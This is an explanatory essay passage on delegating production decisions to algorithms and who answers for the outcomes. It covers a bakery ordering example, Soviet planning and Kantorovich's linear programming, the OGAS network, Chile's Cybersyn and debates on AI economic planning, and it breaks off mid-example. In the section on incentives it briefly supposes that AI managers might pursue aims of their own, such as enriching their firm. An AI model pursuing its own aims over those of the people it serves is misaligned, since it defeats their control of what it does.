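# Algorithmic direction of production and accountability for its outcomes

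## Delegation and accountability: the terms needed

Algorithmic direction of production is the use of software to decide what people make, where goods go and how work proceeds. Examples include central planners' computers, warehouse systems and AI programs that run a shop. Delegation means giving such a system the power to make a decision, and ranges from letting a program advise a person to letting it act alone. Accountability matters because somebody usually has to explain a decision that went wrong. Both ideas are easiest to see in a small decision, such as how many loaves a bakery chain sends to each of its shops in the morning.

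### Four steps from advice to acting alone

Suppose the chain has forty shops and one central bakery, and every shop's order must reach the bakery by four in the afternoon. After years of having shop managers work out the order quantities themselves, the chain buys forecasting software.

At first the software only recommends. It shows the manager a figure, say 140 loaves, and she types in her own order. She can act on things she knows that are not in the program's data, such as that the school next door is shut tomorrow. She still holds the decision right, meaning the recognised authority to make the choice.

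A year later the software fills in the order and sends it once she approves. She sees every number before it takes effect and can refuse it. But she now starts from the program's figure, and on a busy afternoon she can accept it in a second, while disagreeing would take ten minutes. We need evidence to know whether people in that position catch errors, because requiring their approval doesn't guarantee that they do.

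At the third step, the bread order goes out at four unless someone stops it, so a lack of response counts as approval, even if the manager is off sick. She knows the number only if she looks, and her control depends on having an alert, a free moment and a stop button that works.

In the final stage, the software places the order by itself. The shop manager learns that an order was wrong from empty shelves at eleven in the morning or full bins at night, too late to change what was baked. People can still change the settings or switch the software off, but this only affects orders from the next day on. An analyst at head office who has never visited the shop now sets the rules for all forty shops, so some of the control the shop manager lost has passed to the analyst.

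Engineers have used ladders like this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of AI systems that organisations build for themselves, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. A recent version covers AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as email, payments or other software. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They argue that the level is a deliberate design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent may have to consult its user before each action while a crude one runs unattended.

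They also distinguish autonomy from the range of things a system is able to do. Software that sets only the bread order, but does so every night with nobody watching, has more autonomy and fewer powers than software that can sign flour contracts and change prices but must ask each time. So the step on the ladder alone is a poor guide to how much damage a system could cause. One system can also use different steps for different decisions. The chain might let ordinary orders through automatically and send a person any order more than a fifth above last week's.

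### Objective and constraint

Software that places orders needs a definition of a good order. The objective function is the quantity an algorithm is designed to maximize or minimize. A constraint is a limit that any answer must satisfy.

Suppose a loaf costs £1 to bake and sells for £3, leftovers are worth nothing, and the forecast for one shop puts tomorrow's demand anywhere between 100 and 160 loaves with equal likelihood. If the objective is expected profit, another loaf is worth baking as long as its chance of selling, multiplied by £3, exceeds £1. The software therefore orders 140 loaves, the point at which the chance of selling the last one falls to one in three. The shop then sells out about one day in three and throws away about 13 loaves a day on average.

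Now a photograph of full bins embarrasses head office, which changes the objective to minimising waste. Baking nothing would achieve this, so head office adds a constraint that no shop may sell out on more than one day in ten. The forecast and program are unchanged, but the software now orders 154 loaves, and average waste nearly doubles to about 24. Waste rises despite the new objective because the constraint almost entirely determines the size of the order.

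Some constraints are physical. If the ovens can bake only 5,000 loaves a night and the forty shops together need 5,600, some shops will go short, and a program that maximizes profit will send the bread where the last loaf is most likely to sell. Other constraints, like the one-in-ten rule, are policy. The program represents both kinds as inequalities, so a new manager could easily mistake a policy for a physical limit.

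Whoever picked one day in ten made a decision about customers and waste, even though that person never orders a loaf. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that when a system appears to decide something, people chose its objectives, its constraints and the actions open to it. That is plainly true of the bread program. It holds less firmly for systems that learn as they run, because people can choose the goal without foreseeing what the system will do to reach it.

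### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition can be checked, and it is narrower than the common use of "accountable", which people stretch to cover almost anything good about an institution. In the bakery, an area manager asks why sixty loaves went in the bin. The shop manager has to answer, and the area manager can press her, find the answer poor and cut her bonus.

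Bovens was writing about European Union institutions, but his definition also applies elsewhere. Under it, a chain that posts every shop's waste figures on its website is transparent but has not yet accounted to anyone, because no particular person has the job of questioning the figures. Asking customers beforehand what bread they would like is consultation rather than accountability, which concerns past conduct. Bovens's definition requires that consequences be possible, but the forum need not apply them, and they may be informal or even pleasant. The forum can be a court, parliament, auditor, professional body or interest group, and each asks for different things.

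Forums also face what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. The bad bread order passed through a software vendor, a head-office analyst, the executive who bought the system and the manager who did not stop it, and an outsider can hardly tell who contributed what. A forum can hold to account the whole organisation, its head, any member, or each person in proportion to what they did. Bovens thinks the last is morally the most adequate. Holding the organisation to account is much easier, because nobody has to work out the individual contributions first.

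Accountability in this sense is separate from liability and moral responsibility, though the three often occur together. Suppose the program substitutes a seeded loaf for a plain one and a customer with a sesame allergy falls ill. The shop manager may be accountable to head office, meaning she has to explain herself. The chain may be liable to the customer, depending on the country's law. Liability is a legal duty to pay for or repair harm, and strict liability does not require proof that anyone was careless. Moral responsibility concerns whether somebody deserves blame. The manager may have to explain herself and the chain may have to pay even if nobody does.

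A line supposedly from a 1979 IBM training course merges these ideas: "A computer can never be held accountable". It concludes that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. The line's origin is poorly documented. Willison (2025) reports in *A computer can never be held accountable* that the image of the page seems to have first appeared online in a February 2017 tweet. A flood destroyed the original in 2019, and IBM's archivist searched for the presentation without finding it. *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025), an article on IBM's own website, credits the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" but adds no evidence of where it came from.

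The argument's premise is stronger than its conclusion. A bread program can produce a log of its calculations, but it can't be penalised by, for example, losing a bonus. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes developing ways for the state and third parties to hold a potentially harmful AI agent to account directly, or else to pursue its owner or someone else connected with it. Even without such measures, the conclusion follows only if whoever makes a decision must also answer for it, and organisations often separate the two roles. A minister, for example, answers to parliament for decisions that officials took. Someone could answer for the bread program in the same way, provided the chain has said who.

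### When nobody could have known

*The responsibility gap* (2004), by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, argues that the usual division of responsibility between maker and user fails for machines that keep learning after delivery. Matthias starts from the premise that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they could control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts. An ordinary machine's operating manual passes control from maker to user by listing what the device will do, so the user answers for normal operation and the maker for defects. A machine that keeps learning changes its own rules in response to what it encounters, so neither the maker nor the user can predict what it will do.

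Matthias's example is a lift system that learns the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the optimum, but not how a particular lift will behave on a particular morning. A system that learns by trial and error also has to try things that fail. Bread software that occasionally sends a shop too little, to test whether demand has shifted, would be doing the same. Matthias calls it a responsibility gap when harm occurs and no person had enough control or knowledge to be fairly blamed for it.

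Another of Matthias's examples suggests a different conclusion, though. It is a program that looks for lung cancer in tissue samples, built to miss hardly any cancers even though it then alarms healthy people more often. Matthias concludes that the programmer did the best he could and is not to blame for the false alarms. He may be right, but the programmer did choose which patients would bear the errors, much as the bakery chose between running out of stock and throwing it away. Matthias also considers having a doctor check each result, but sets the idea aside because the machine is meant for places that have no such expert. He says in the same paper that human supervision may be impossible in principle "or for economic reasons", but forgoing supervision for economic reasons is a decision about staff.

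Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, built the main reply on this kind of observation. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014), she separates two decisions that the gap argument merges. People can decide to put a machine into use that nobody can predict without also accepting that nobody will answer for it. Strict liability already makes people answer for outcomes they could not control, and the public expects engineers to account for what they build. Johnson grants that a gap could open, but argues that the cause would be human choices, "not technological complexity".

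Matthias and Johnson are partly addressing different questions. Matthias says early on that he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together, while Johnson takes the issue to be accountability in Bovens's sense. Her reply succeeds for accountability, because a company can always name someone who must explain and a legislature can always name someone who must pay. It is weaker against the claim about blame, since naming a person does not give her the knowledge she lacked. Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some of these gaps are welcome. Johnson's version of the question is more useful for production systems, where people usually need an explanation, a repair and a changed setting.

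A chain of forty shops with sixty products each makes 2,400 orders a day. One person who spends ten seconds on each order needs six hours and forty minutes to review them all, without taking a break or looking anything up. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes this situation in companies that run many AI agents, where responsibility is lost once automated decisions come faster than people can check them. The chain could hire more reviewers, let fewer orders through automatically, or admit that nobody reviews individual orders and answer for the results as a company. Keeping one reviewer and calling the arrangement human oversight is easier than any of these, but that reviewer can then be blamed for orders they had no time to check properly.

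In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls that exposure a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators inferred it from another tank that stayed full. Managers had also tolerated a recurring clog in the pipes for weeks. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but left open charges against the safety driver. Investigators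 later reported that the software had misidentified the victim and that the car's factory-fitted automatic braking was switched off in self-driving mode.

Elish does not claim that the operators did nothing wrong; the Uber driver may have been watching a video. She studies how the public and the press assign blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. Operators are not always blamed when a system fails. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By the time the story came out, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer after months of inquiry, and the technicians had had no way to see the error.

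Sometimes the rules determine in advance who becomes the crumple zone. Elish notes that under an aircraft autopilot's certification, it counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the pilot is the only component that can have failed. A bakery that sends out orders "unless stopped" puts its shop managers in a similar position.

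An assessment of any system that directs production therefore has to answer three questions, not only whether somebody took the blame. The first is which decision was delegated, at which step, and under whose objective and constraints. The second is what followed for output and for the people affected. The third is who answered for the outcome, to which forum and with what at stake, and whether that person could have changed the result.

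## Soviet and Chilean planning by computer

Gosplan, the Soviet state planning committee, told factories what to make and who would receive it. Its main tool was the material balance, a two-column sheet that officials drew up for each important product, in tonnes or metres instead of roubles. One column listed next year's supply from production, stocks and imports, and the other listed everyone who needed the product. If the supply of steel fell short, officials raised the steel target, cut a user's allocation or told factories to use less steel in each tractor.

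But every correction put other sheets out of balance. Making more steel takes more coal, for example, and mining that coal takes steel. Planners had as many as 2,000 sheets to reconcile by hand, so they could follow these effects for only a round or two before the year began. They often closed the remaining gaps by giving households less.

### From balance sheets to an equation

Wassily Leontief, an economist who grew up in St Petersburg and made his career at Harvard, put all the sheets into one equation:

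x = Ax + d

Here x lists total outputs, and d lists what reaches final users such as households, the army and foreign buyers. A is a table showing how much of each product an industry uses to make one unit of its own, so Ax is what the industries themselves consume.

Take an economy that produces only coal and steel. A tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, a tonne of coal takes a fifth of a tonne of steel, and final users are to get 50 tonnes of coal and 80 of steel. The equation then has two lines:

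coal = 0.5 × steel + 50

steel = 0.2 × coal + 80

Both outputs come to 100 tonnes. The government then wants nine more tonnes of steel for final users. A planner working by hand raises steel output by nine tonnes, which takes 4.5 more tonnes of coal. Producing that coal takes 0.9 tonnes of steel, which takes another 0.45 tonnes of coal, and so on. The additions total ten tonnes of steel and five of coal. A computer can avoid these repeated rounds by solving all the equations at once, whether there are two products or several hundred.

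This method, input-output analysis, shows whether a plan's inputs and outputs balance. It can't show whether another plan would be better, because the matrix A holds only one combination of inputs for each product, and the method assumes that their proportions stay the same at any scale. Soviet statisticians compiled a large table of this kind for 1959, but Gosplan went on allocating supplies by material balances, partly because its orders went to ministries and factories, while the rows of the table were products that several ministries might make.

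### Kantorovich and the best plan

The mathematics for choosing among recipes began with a production problem that the laboratory of the Soviet Plywood Trust brought to mathematicians at Leningrad State University in the late 1930s. *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (Kantorovich, 1939) put forward a solution that also applied to dividing fuel among boilers, crops among fields or work among machines, since all of these led to the same few mathematical problems. Economists now call such a problem a linear programme, which maximises or minimises a weighted sum subject to limits that are also weighted sums.

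Suppose a plant makes sets of one frame and one lid. In an hour, machine A can make 6 frames or 12 lids, machine B can make 6 frames or 3 lids, and either can split its time. If each machine makes whole sets, A spends 40 minutes on frames and 20 on lids and makes 4 sets. B does the reverse and makes 2, so the plant makes 6 sets an hour.

The plant makes more sets if it compares how many lids it loses by making a frame on each machine. It loses two lids for each frame made on machine A but only half a lid for each frame made on B, so B should make only frames. A then spends 20 minutes of each hour making 2 frames and 40 minutes making 8 lids. With B's 6 frames, the plant now gets 8 sets an hour from the same two machines.

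If this plant received a finished frame from a neighbouring plant, it could shift a little of machine A's time from frames to lids and make two-thirds of a set more. Receiving one lid would add one-third of a set. These gains are shadow prices, the amounts by which the best result improves with one more unit of something scarce.

These prices also show that 8 sets is the maximum. An hour of machine A is worth 4 sets whichever part it makes, since 6 × 2/3 and 12 × 1/3 both equal 4. An hour of machine B is worth 4 sets if it makes frames and 1 if it makes lids. Together the machines can make parts worth at most 8 in an hour, and each complete set is worth 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, so they cannot make more than 8 sets.

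Shadow prices let a planner delegate some decisions. B's foreman needs no instructions beyond the prices, because frames pay four times as well as lids. A's foreman earns the same either way, so somebody still has to tell him to make 2 frames and 8 lids. The method works inside a workshop, but the economists Mises, Lange and Hayek disagreed about whether planners could find such prices for a whole economy.

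In Kantorovich's illustration, seven machines of three types make an item of two parts. The plant makes 77 items a day if each type of machine makes both parts in equal numbers, and 86 under the best division of work. He admitted he had not tried to make it realistic. His example about cutting wood is closer to what a factory does. Carpenters need 100 sets of boards, each with one board of 2.9 metres, one of 2.1 and one of 1.5, and have timber in 7.4-metre lengths. Cutting one set from each length uses 100 lengths and wastes 90 metres. Combining three cutting patterns uses 90 lengths and wastes 16 metres.

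His procedure searched for the shadow prices, which he called resolving multipliers. Van de Panne and Rahnamat show in *The First Algorithm for Linear Programming* that the procedure is equivalent to a version of the simplex method. George Dantzig devised the simplex method independently in the United States in 1947, and it became the standard way of solving such problems.

Industry representatives who heard Kantorovich in 1939 wanted his work published, yet Soviet planners made little use of it for about twenty years. This was partly because putting a price on an hour of machine time conflicted with the Marxist teaching that value comes from labour. A book in which Kantorovich applied his prices to the whole economy went unpublished from 1942 until 1959. In the West, the economist Tjalling Koopmans recognised in *A Note About Kantorovich's Paper* (1960) that all of Kantorovich's 1939 problems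 were linear programmes. The two men shared the Nobel Prize in economics in 1975, according to Econlib.

Kantorovich was wrong to argue that most of these problems did not arise under capitalism because, he said, owners simply made whatever paid best. Western oil refiners and airlines adopted linear programming, and electricity grid operators use the same mathematics to decide which power stations run. These users had an advantage over Gosplan because a company scheduling its own machines can usually measure how fast they run.

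### How targets corrupted the figures

Kantorovich knew that his method depended on its data. Writing about crops, he warned that wrong yield estimates could produce wrong plans in individual cases, but he expected the method to help on average. That expectation is reasonable if errors are accidental and partly cancel out, but Soviet factories had reasons to err in one direction.

A director's bonus depended on meeting the annual target, and planners set each year's target by adding something to the previous year's output. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Suppose the director of Kantorovich's machine shop has a target of 77 sets a day. If he adopts the new method and makes 86, he earns his bonus that year, but his later targets will rise above 86 and the shop will have no slack left to meet them. If he keeps the method to himself and makes 79, he can collect his bonus for a long time.

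Hidden capacity then makes the calculation itself wrong. Suppose the foreman of machine B reports that it makes 4 frames an hour instead of 6. The linear programme still assigns B only frames, but its best plan falls from 8 sets to 6⅔. The planners cannot detect the lie from the arithmetic, which proves that 6⅔ is the most the plant can make at the reported rates. A better computer would produce the same answer sooner, and the foreman would still meet his target with a third of his capacity in reserve.

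To draw out hidden reserves, Soviet authorities let workers and managers propose a "counterplan" above their official target, and in later decades paid them bonuses for doing so. But a director who expected next year's target to be based on this year's result still had reason to offer only a small increase.

The choice of measure also caused damage. The magazine Cosmonaut describes how fixed prices and plan targets rewarded enterprises for producing badly made surpluses or heavier products. This was the same problem as the bakery's waste target, but on a national scale, and the people being measured could also influence the figures. When slack and heavier goods were not enough to meet the target, managers reported output that did not exist. The practice was common enough for Russian to have an everyday word for it, *pripiski*, roughly "written-in extras".

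### The network that Moscow did not build

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, animals and societies, gave Soviet reformers a respectable language for proposing reform. *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, by the historian Gerovitch, describes an early proposal by Colonel Anatoly Kitov, a specialist in military computing, for an underground network of computer centres that would serve the armed forces and work on economic problems in peacetime. The military refused to share its facilities. Kitov, who had also criticised how the defence ministry used computers, lost his post and his Party membership.

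Viktor Glushkov, director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, took up the idea in 1962 with a far larger plan, known by its Russian initials, OGAS. According to the New East Digital Archive, it would have connected some 20,000 mainframes at major production sites to hundreds of regional centres and a hub in Moscow. The state would still have made decisions by plan rather than market price. According to CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*, Glushkov expected computer models to make those decisions faster and also hoped for electronic money.

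Supporters also thought OGAS would fix the perverse incentives. It could have helped where machines can do the measuring, as with electricity or tonnes of coal on a conveyor. But it could not have stopped a director from understating what his lathes could make, because meters measure only what a factory actually produces.

On 1 October 1970 Glushkov went to the Kremlin to ask the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, to fund the national computer network. He had expected General Secretary Leonid Brezhnev and Premier Aleksei Kosygin to back him, but both were absent, and Finance Minister Vasily Garbuzov pushed through a counterproposal, according to The Calvert Journal. The Party congress the following spring endorsed more local computer systems but left out the national network.

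Historians mostly blame the bureaucracy. TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was* lists the ministries, the Central Statistical Administration and Gosplan as the main opponents, and says the latter two feared losing influence. In Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009), Gerovitch describes officials who stalled the reform with endless reviews and reorganisations. Benjamin Peters, who wrote a history of the project, blames unregulated competition among self-interested institutions. MIT Press Bookstore sums up his comparison with the American ARPANET: "The capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists."

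A Times Higher Education review of Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* suggests that ARPANET's arrival in 1969 doomed the rigid Soviet design. This is doubtful, because the American network helped Glushkov get his hearing a year later.

Soviet planners faced a shortage of computers as well as political difficulties. The Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow was founded in 1963 to design a computerised system for managing the economy. It received its first computer in 1967 and had to install it in a local school. Its first network consisted of two machines. Baltic Worlds reports that all of Lithuania had nine computers in 1968. The institute eventually gave up on a working information system and developed mathematical models of optimal plans instead.

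American intelligence mistook the Soviet proposals for actual policy. The CIA warned in the 1960s of a "Unified Information Net", and an adviser to President Kennedy wrote that if America went on neglecting cybernetics, "we are finished". When Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, visited the Soviet Union in 1964, the only modern automated production facility he could find was a champagne bottling plant.

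Soviet planners never delegated directing the economy to a computer. Mathematicians gave advice, and officials kept the authority to decide. The poor record of Soviet planning is therefore weak evidence about whether OGAS would have worked, and the obstruction OGAS met is no evidence that it would have succeeded.

### Who paid for a failed plan

Under Stalin, reporting an accurate figure could be as dangerous as missing a target. When the 1937 census counted millions fewer people than he had announced, the police arrested the statisticians in charge and shot several of them. Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of Gosplan, lost his post in 1949 over charges that included setting industry's targets too low. The state executed him in 1950, but the purge had more to do with rivalry among Stalin's lieutenants than with planning.

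After Stalin's death, a manager who missed a target was more likely to lose a bonus or a job than his freedom. Lying carried a greater risk, but only if someone exposed it. In 1959 Aleksei Larionov, Party chief of the Ryazan region, promised to triple the region's meat deliveries in a year. Farms slaughtered dairy cows and breeding stock, and officials bought meat in neighbouring regions to count as their own. Ryazan declared success and Larionov became a Hero of Socialist Labour. Deliveries collapsed the next year, the fraud came out and he killed himself. A 1961 decree made falsifying plan reports punishable by up to three years in prison. Nikita Khrushchev, who had demanded that the country overtake America in meat production and held up Ryazan as an example, stayed in power until 1964.

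The same thing happened in Uzbekistan, where officials reported millions of tonnes of cotton that nobody had grown. In the 1980s, courts convicted thousands of people there, from farm officials to a minister. The leaders in Moscow who had kept raising the republic's cotton target faced no charges for raising it.

In Bovens's terms, factories and regions were the actors and the level above them was the forum. Officials at that level checked whether a factory had met its target, but seldom whether the target made sense. Customers who received heavy, badly made goods had no forum in which to question anyone. In the case of OGAS, Garbuzov remained finance minister until his death in 1985, while Glushkov kept his institute and honours and kept promoting the network until he died in 1982.

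### Chile's early-warning system

Chile's experiment was much smaller, and its designers worried from the start about giving the centre too much power. Salvador Allende, a socialist who became president in 1970, took the big mines and 68 other companies into state ownership by the end of 1971. In many factories the state replaced managers with its own appointees, called interventors, and the parties in his coalition divided the posts equally, regardless of the talent each had to offer. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a young engineer at the state development agency CORFO, asked for help in a letter to Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics to management. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) is a history of the project that followed and draws on Beer's papers and interviews with the project's engineers.

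Beer explained the plan to Allende that November. The president insisted that the system be "decentralising, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic". The team called it Project Cybersyn, from "cybernetics" and "synergy".

Engineers visited plants and chose about five indicators for each, such as raw materials, energy or output. They called one indicator, the share of workers absent that day, "social unease". Each firm sent its figures to Santiago daily by telex, a network of machines that exchange typed messages. A program on the one mainframe the government could spare for the project compared each figure with an acceptable range and with its past trend.

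If a cement works normally produced between 950 and 1,050 tonnes a day, the program would discard a reading of 990, since nobody needed to act on it. A reading of 850 would set off a warning, and a steady decline within the normal range might too. Beer wanted senior managers to see only the exceptions, because daily detail would otherwise overwhelm them.

The procedure for handling warnings was the most original part of the design. At first, only the plant's interventor would receive a warning, and he had a fixed time to deal with the problem as he saw fit. If the figure was still abnormal after that time, the team alerted the committee for that branch of industry. An unsolved problem could then move up to CORFO's general management and finally to its senior leadership.

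The grace period therefore determined how much freedom a factory had. With a two-week period, a director could run the plant with little interference, whereas with no grace period, the same telexes and software would report every problem to the capital the same day. Engineers set the period for each firm, a task that Beer called "designing freedom".

In practice, the rule may hardly have been applied. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office processed the figures every afternoon and sent the results to CORFO's telex room without notifying the interventors. He was recalling events from thirty years earlier, but he had run the operation. If he was right, the interventors in effect had no grace period. Firms often had to be chased for their daily figures.

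Cybersyn had four parts, which got very different distances.

| Part | Purpose | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernet | Telex links between firms and Santiago | The only part in regular government use |
| Cyberstride | Daily search for abnormal figures and trends | First printout in March 1972; ran, but seemingly without the grace period |
| CHECO | Simulation of the Chilean economy | Stayed experimental |
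| Opsroom | Room with seven chairs and wall screens for decisions | Prototype finished in December 1972; never operational |

By May 1973 the system included, at least to some degree, just over a quarter of the nationalised firms, which together earned half of the sector's revenue. This was a fast start for a country with perhaps fifty computers. But Chile never completely implemented the design (Medina, 2011, *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*), so it was never tested as a whole.

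### The October strike

The telex network proved useful in October 1972, when truck owners, shopkeepers and professional associations tried to shut the economy down. Flores set up an emergency centre where officials and members of the Cybersyn team followed about 2,000 telexes a day from across the country. They could see which supplies were running out and where, and send the few available vehicles. Gustavo Silva, an energy official at CORFO, credited the network with coordinating 200 trucks with loyal drivers to counter the effects of a strike by 40,000 drivers.

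The government survived, though Allende had to bring three senior military officers into his cabinet. Flores became minister of the economy soon after. Both he and Silva had reason to judge the network favorably, and nobody can say how the strike would have ended without it. The network helped by letting people communicate quickly. The software that searched for anomalies had no clear role, and officials made the decisions themselves.

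After the strike, CORFO used the network to write a daily report on production and transport for the president, with figures a few days old. Officials had previously waited about six months for economic statistics. This was probably Cybersyn's most solid achievement, and it required only collecting figures from factories and adding them up.

### Workers or ministers in control?

Beer and his critics disagreed about whom the system served. He wanted workers to help build the models of their own factories, and planned a simple version of the operations room, with blackboards instead of screens, for every nationalised plant. At MADEMSA, a maker of electrical appliances, the interventor (the state-appointed manager) reported that employees used the indicators as a basis for bonuses and to encourage collective output. But he also directed the state computing agency, and the plant dropped the project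 when he left.

Opponents saw the system as a tool for surveillance. A right-wing Chilean magazine announced that the government was controlling people by computer, and British science journals called the system overly centralised. Brazil's military dictatorship and South Africa's apartheid government both invited Beer to build a similar one. He had warned that if officials adopted his tools without the rest of his approach, the tools could become "instruments of oppression".

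Events in the factories do not fully support either picture. The team had instructions to work with the workers' committees, but engineers often talked down to workers or dealt only with management, and most workers never learned that Cybersyn existed. Tomás Kohn, who modelled textile plants, wrote to Beer in April 1973 that he had not met one manager "really motivated by the central concept". He said managers accepted the work as a more effective way to do traditional management.

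On this evidence, Cybersyn tended to favour central control, because it sent information to Santiago but gave the shop floor very little power. Officials in Santiago could do little with the information, because the indicators covered materials and output, while inflation, hoarding, strikes and political infighting were severely disrupting the economy. Beer later conceded that his model could not adequately represent the changes under Allende.

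On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew the government, and Allende died in the presidential palace. The new regime imprisoned Flores for three years because he had been a minister, so nobody held a hearing on how Cybersyn had performed. Officers tried and failed to work out what the system did, then dismantled the operations room.

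## Could AI plan a whole economy?

Neither Gosplan nor Cybersyn settled whether a computer could plan an economy. Economists have argued over whether such planning could work in principle since 1920, in the socialist calculation debate. It began in Vienna after the First World War, when Otto Neurath took wartime planning as proof that a state could direct a complex economy, perhaps without money, and his colleague Ludwig von Mises disagreed. The main claims that followed are specific enough to test.

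### Four claims about planning

Mises's claim was about capital goods, meaning the machines, buildings and materials used to make other things. Suppose a ministry can build a railway bridge from steel or concrete, and engineers confirm that either would stand. The better choice depends on what else people could have made with the materials. In a market, prices roughly reflect these alternatives, because other builders bid for the same steel. If the state owns all the steel and concrete, nobody trades them, so no prices form and the ministry cannot tell which bridge costs more.

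Mises argued that rational calculation was impossible under socialism, not that socialism itself was impossible, as the economist Lynne Kiesling points out in *AI and Economic Calculation*, a post on the blog Knowledge Problem. A planner who could reliably rank projects that use steel without a market in steel would refute him. Kantorovich's shadow prices allowed this kind of ranking, but only for a workshop whose product somebody had already chosen.

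Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, answered in 1936 that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error. Suppose the board prices steel at 100 a tonne, and mills offer 1,000 tonnes while factories order 1,200. The board raises the price to 110 so that mills offer more and factories order less, and it keeps adjusting the price until the two amounts match. Households would still choose their own jobs and purchases. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, Lange wrote that a computer could now solve the equations "in less than a second" (quoted by Martinelli in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*). Lange's scheme fails if conditions change faster than the board can adjust, or if managers have no reason to respond to its prices.

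In 1945, Friedrich Hayek objected that nobody could give the board the facts it needed. These facts are scattered among millions of people and change by the hour, and many are tacit, meaning that people use them but cannot easily write them down or pass them on. In Martinelli's example, a woman called Sarah needs a car to get to work, and an efficient plan would have to include the fact that the local mechanic is her uncle and would give her a discount. If Hayek was right, planners should do worst where conditions are most local and changeable, and better as more of this knowledge can be recorded.

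In 1993 Cockshott and Cottrell argued that modern computers could balance a detailed plan in physical units and hours of labour instead of money. This is the easiest of the four claims to test, and they were right about the arithmetic. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) reports solving an input-output system of 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second, whereas Gosplan's officials never managed a comparable task by hand.

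### What AI makes easier

These arguments involve four separate obstacles, and progress on one can be mistaken for progress on all of them. For example, a ministry that plans bread for a whole country has to calculate how much flour each bakery needs (computation) and find out that a school is shut tomorrow (information). It needs bakery managers to report their ovens' capacity honestly (incentives). Somebody also has to decide how much river pollution or night work to accept in exchange for cheap bread (the choice of a goal).

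Computers have largely removed the first obstacle, at least for a fixed list of products with known recipes. Samothrakis (2024), who wants more planning, agrees in *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies* that solving the tables is no longer a computing problem. He adds that the calculation is harder for real factories, because their recipes change with scale.

AI helps with information too, but less completely. Pałka (2020), in *Algorithmic Central Planning*, argues that phones, online ratings and connected appliances already collect the information Hayek thought nobody could collect. He also writes that Google, Facebook and Amazon know people's preferences better than the people do. This goes too far, because a purchase record shows only what somebody picked from the goods on offer at the prices of the day. Samothrakis warns that a planner who spent years perfecting the production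 tables of 2023 would end up in 2030 with an economy perfected for 2023. He repeats a story from the film-maker Adam Curtis in which Gosplan's computers predicted a demand for stacked heels, but the fashion had passed by the time factories knew how to make them. Faster forecasting would shorten that delay, but somebody would still have to make a new kind of shoe and offer it to learn what people think of it.

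Incentives are an even harder problem. In the thought experiment *Max*, Parson (2020) imagines an AI of that name that runs the economy with unlimited computing power. The simplest version, Quantity Max, sends every firm its supplies and an output quota, and all the amounts match. Managers can still lower quality, skim off supplies or mistreat their staff wherever Max cannot monitor them. More detailed orders would leave less room for this, but would also remove the reason for having human managers. Replacing them with separate AI managers would not end the problem, because those systems might have aims of their own, such as enriching their firm.

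AI helps least with choosing a goal. It can forecast how making bread cheaper would affect rivers, but a forecast cannot determine how much harm to rivers is acceptable in exchange for cheaper bread. A planning program needs that tradeoff expressed as a number, whereas politicians can leave it vague.

### Two cafés and a headquarters

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) express the information argument as a mathematical model of a headquarters and two managers, who might each run a café. The three parties first agree on who owns the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they share the proceeds according to the Shapley value, which pays each party its average contribution across every order in which the three could join the business. The managers cannot do business with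 each other unless headquarters takes part.

The result depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times as much an extra bit of effort yields when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one. Local autonomy, α, is what a manager's extra effort yields when she runs her café alone, as a fraction of what it yields when she runs it with headquarters. At α = 0 she can achieve nothing alone, and at α = 1 she does just as well without headquarters.

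Suppose an extra hour of a manager's effort adds £6 when she and headquarters run her café together. Three parties can join in six orders:

- In two of the six, she joins last. Everyone and everything is then already in the business, so it makes no difference who owns the cafés, and these orders drop out of the comparison.
- In one, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager.
- In the other three, she joins before headquarters and can rely only on what she owns.

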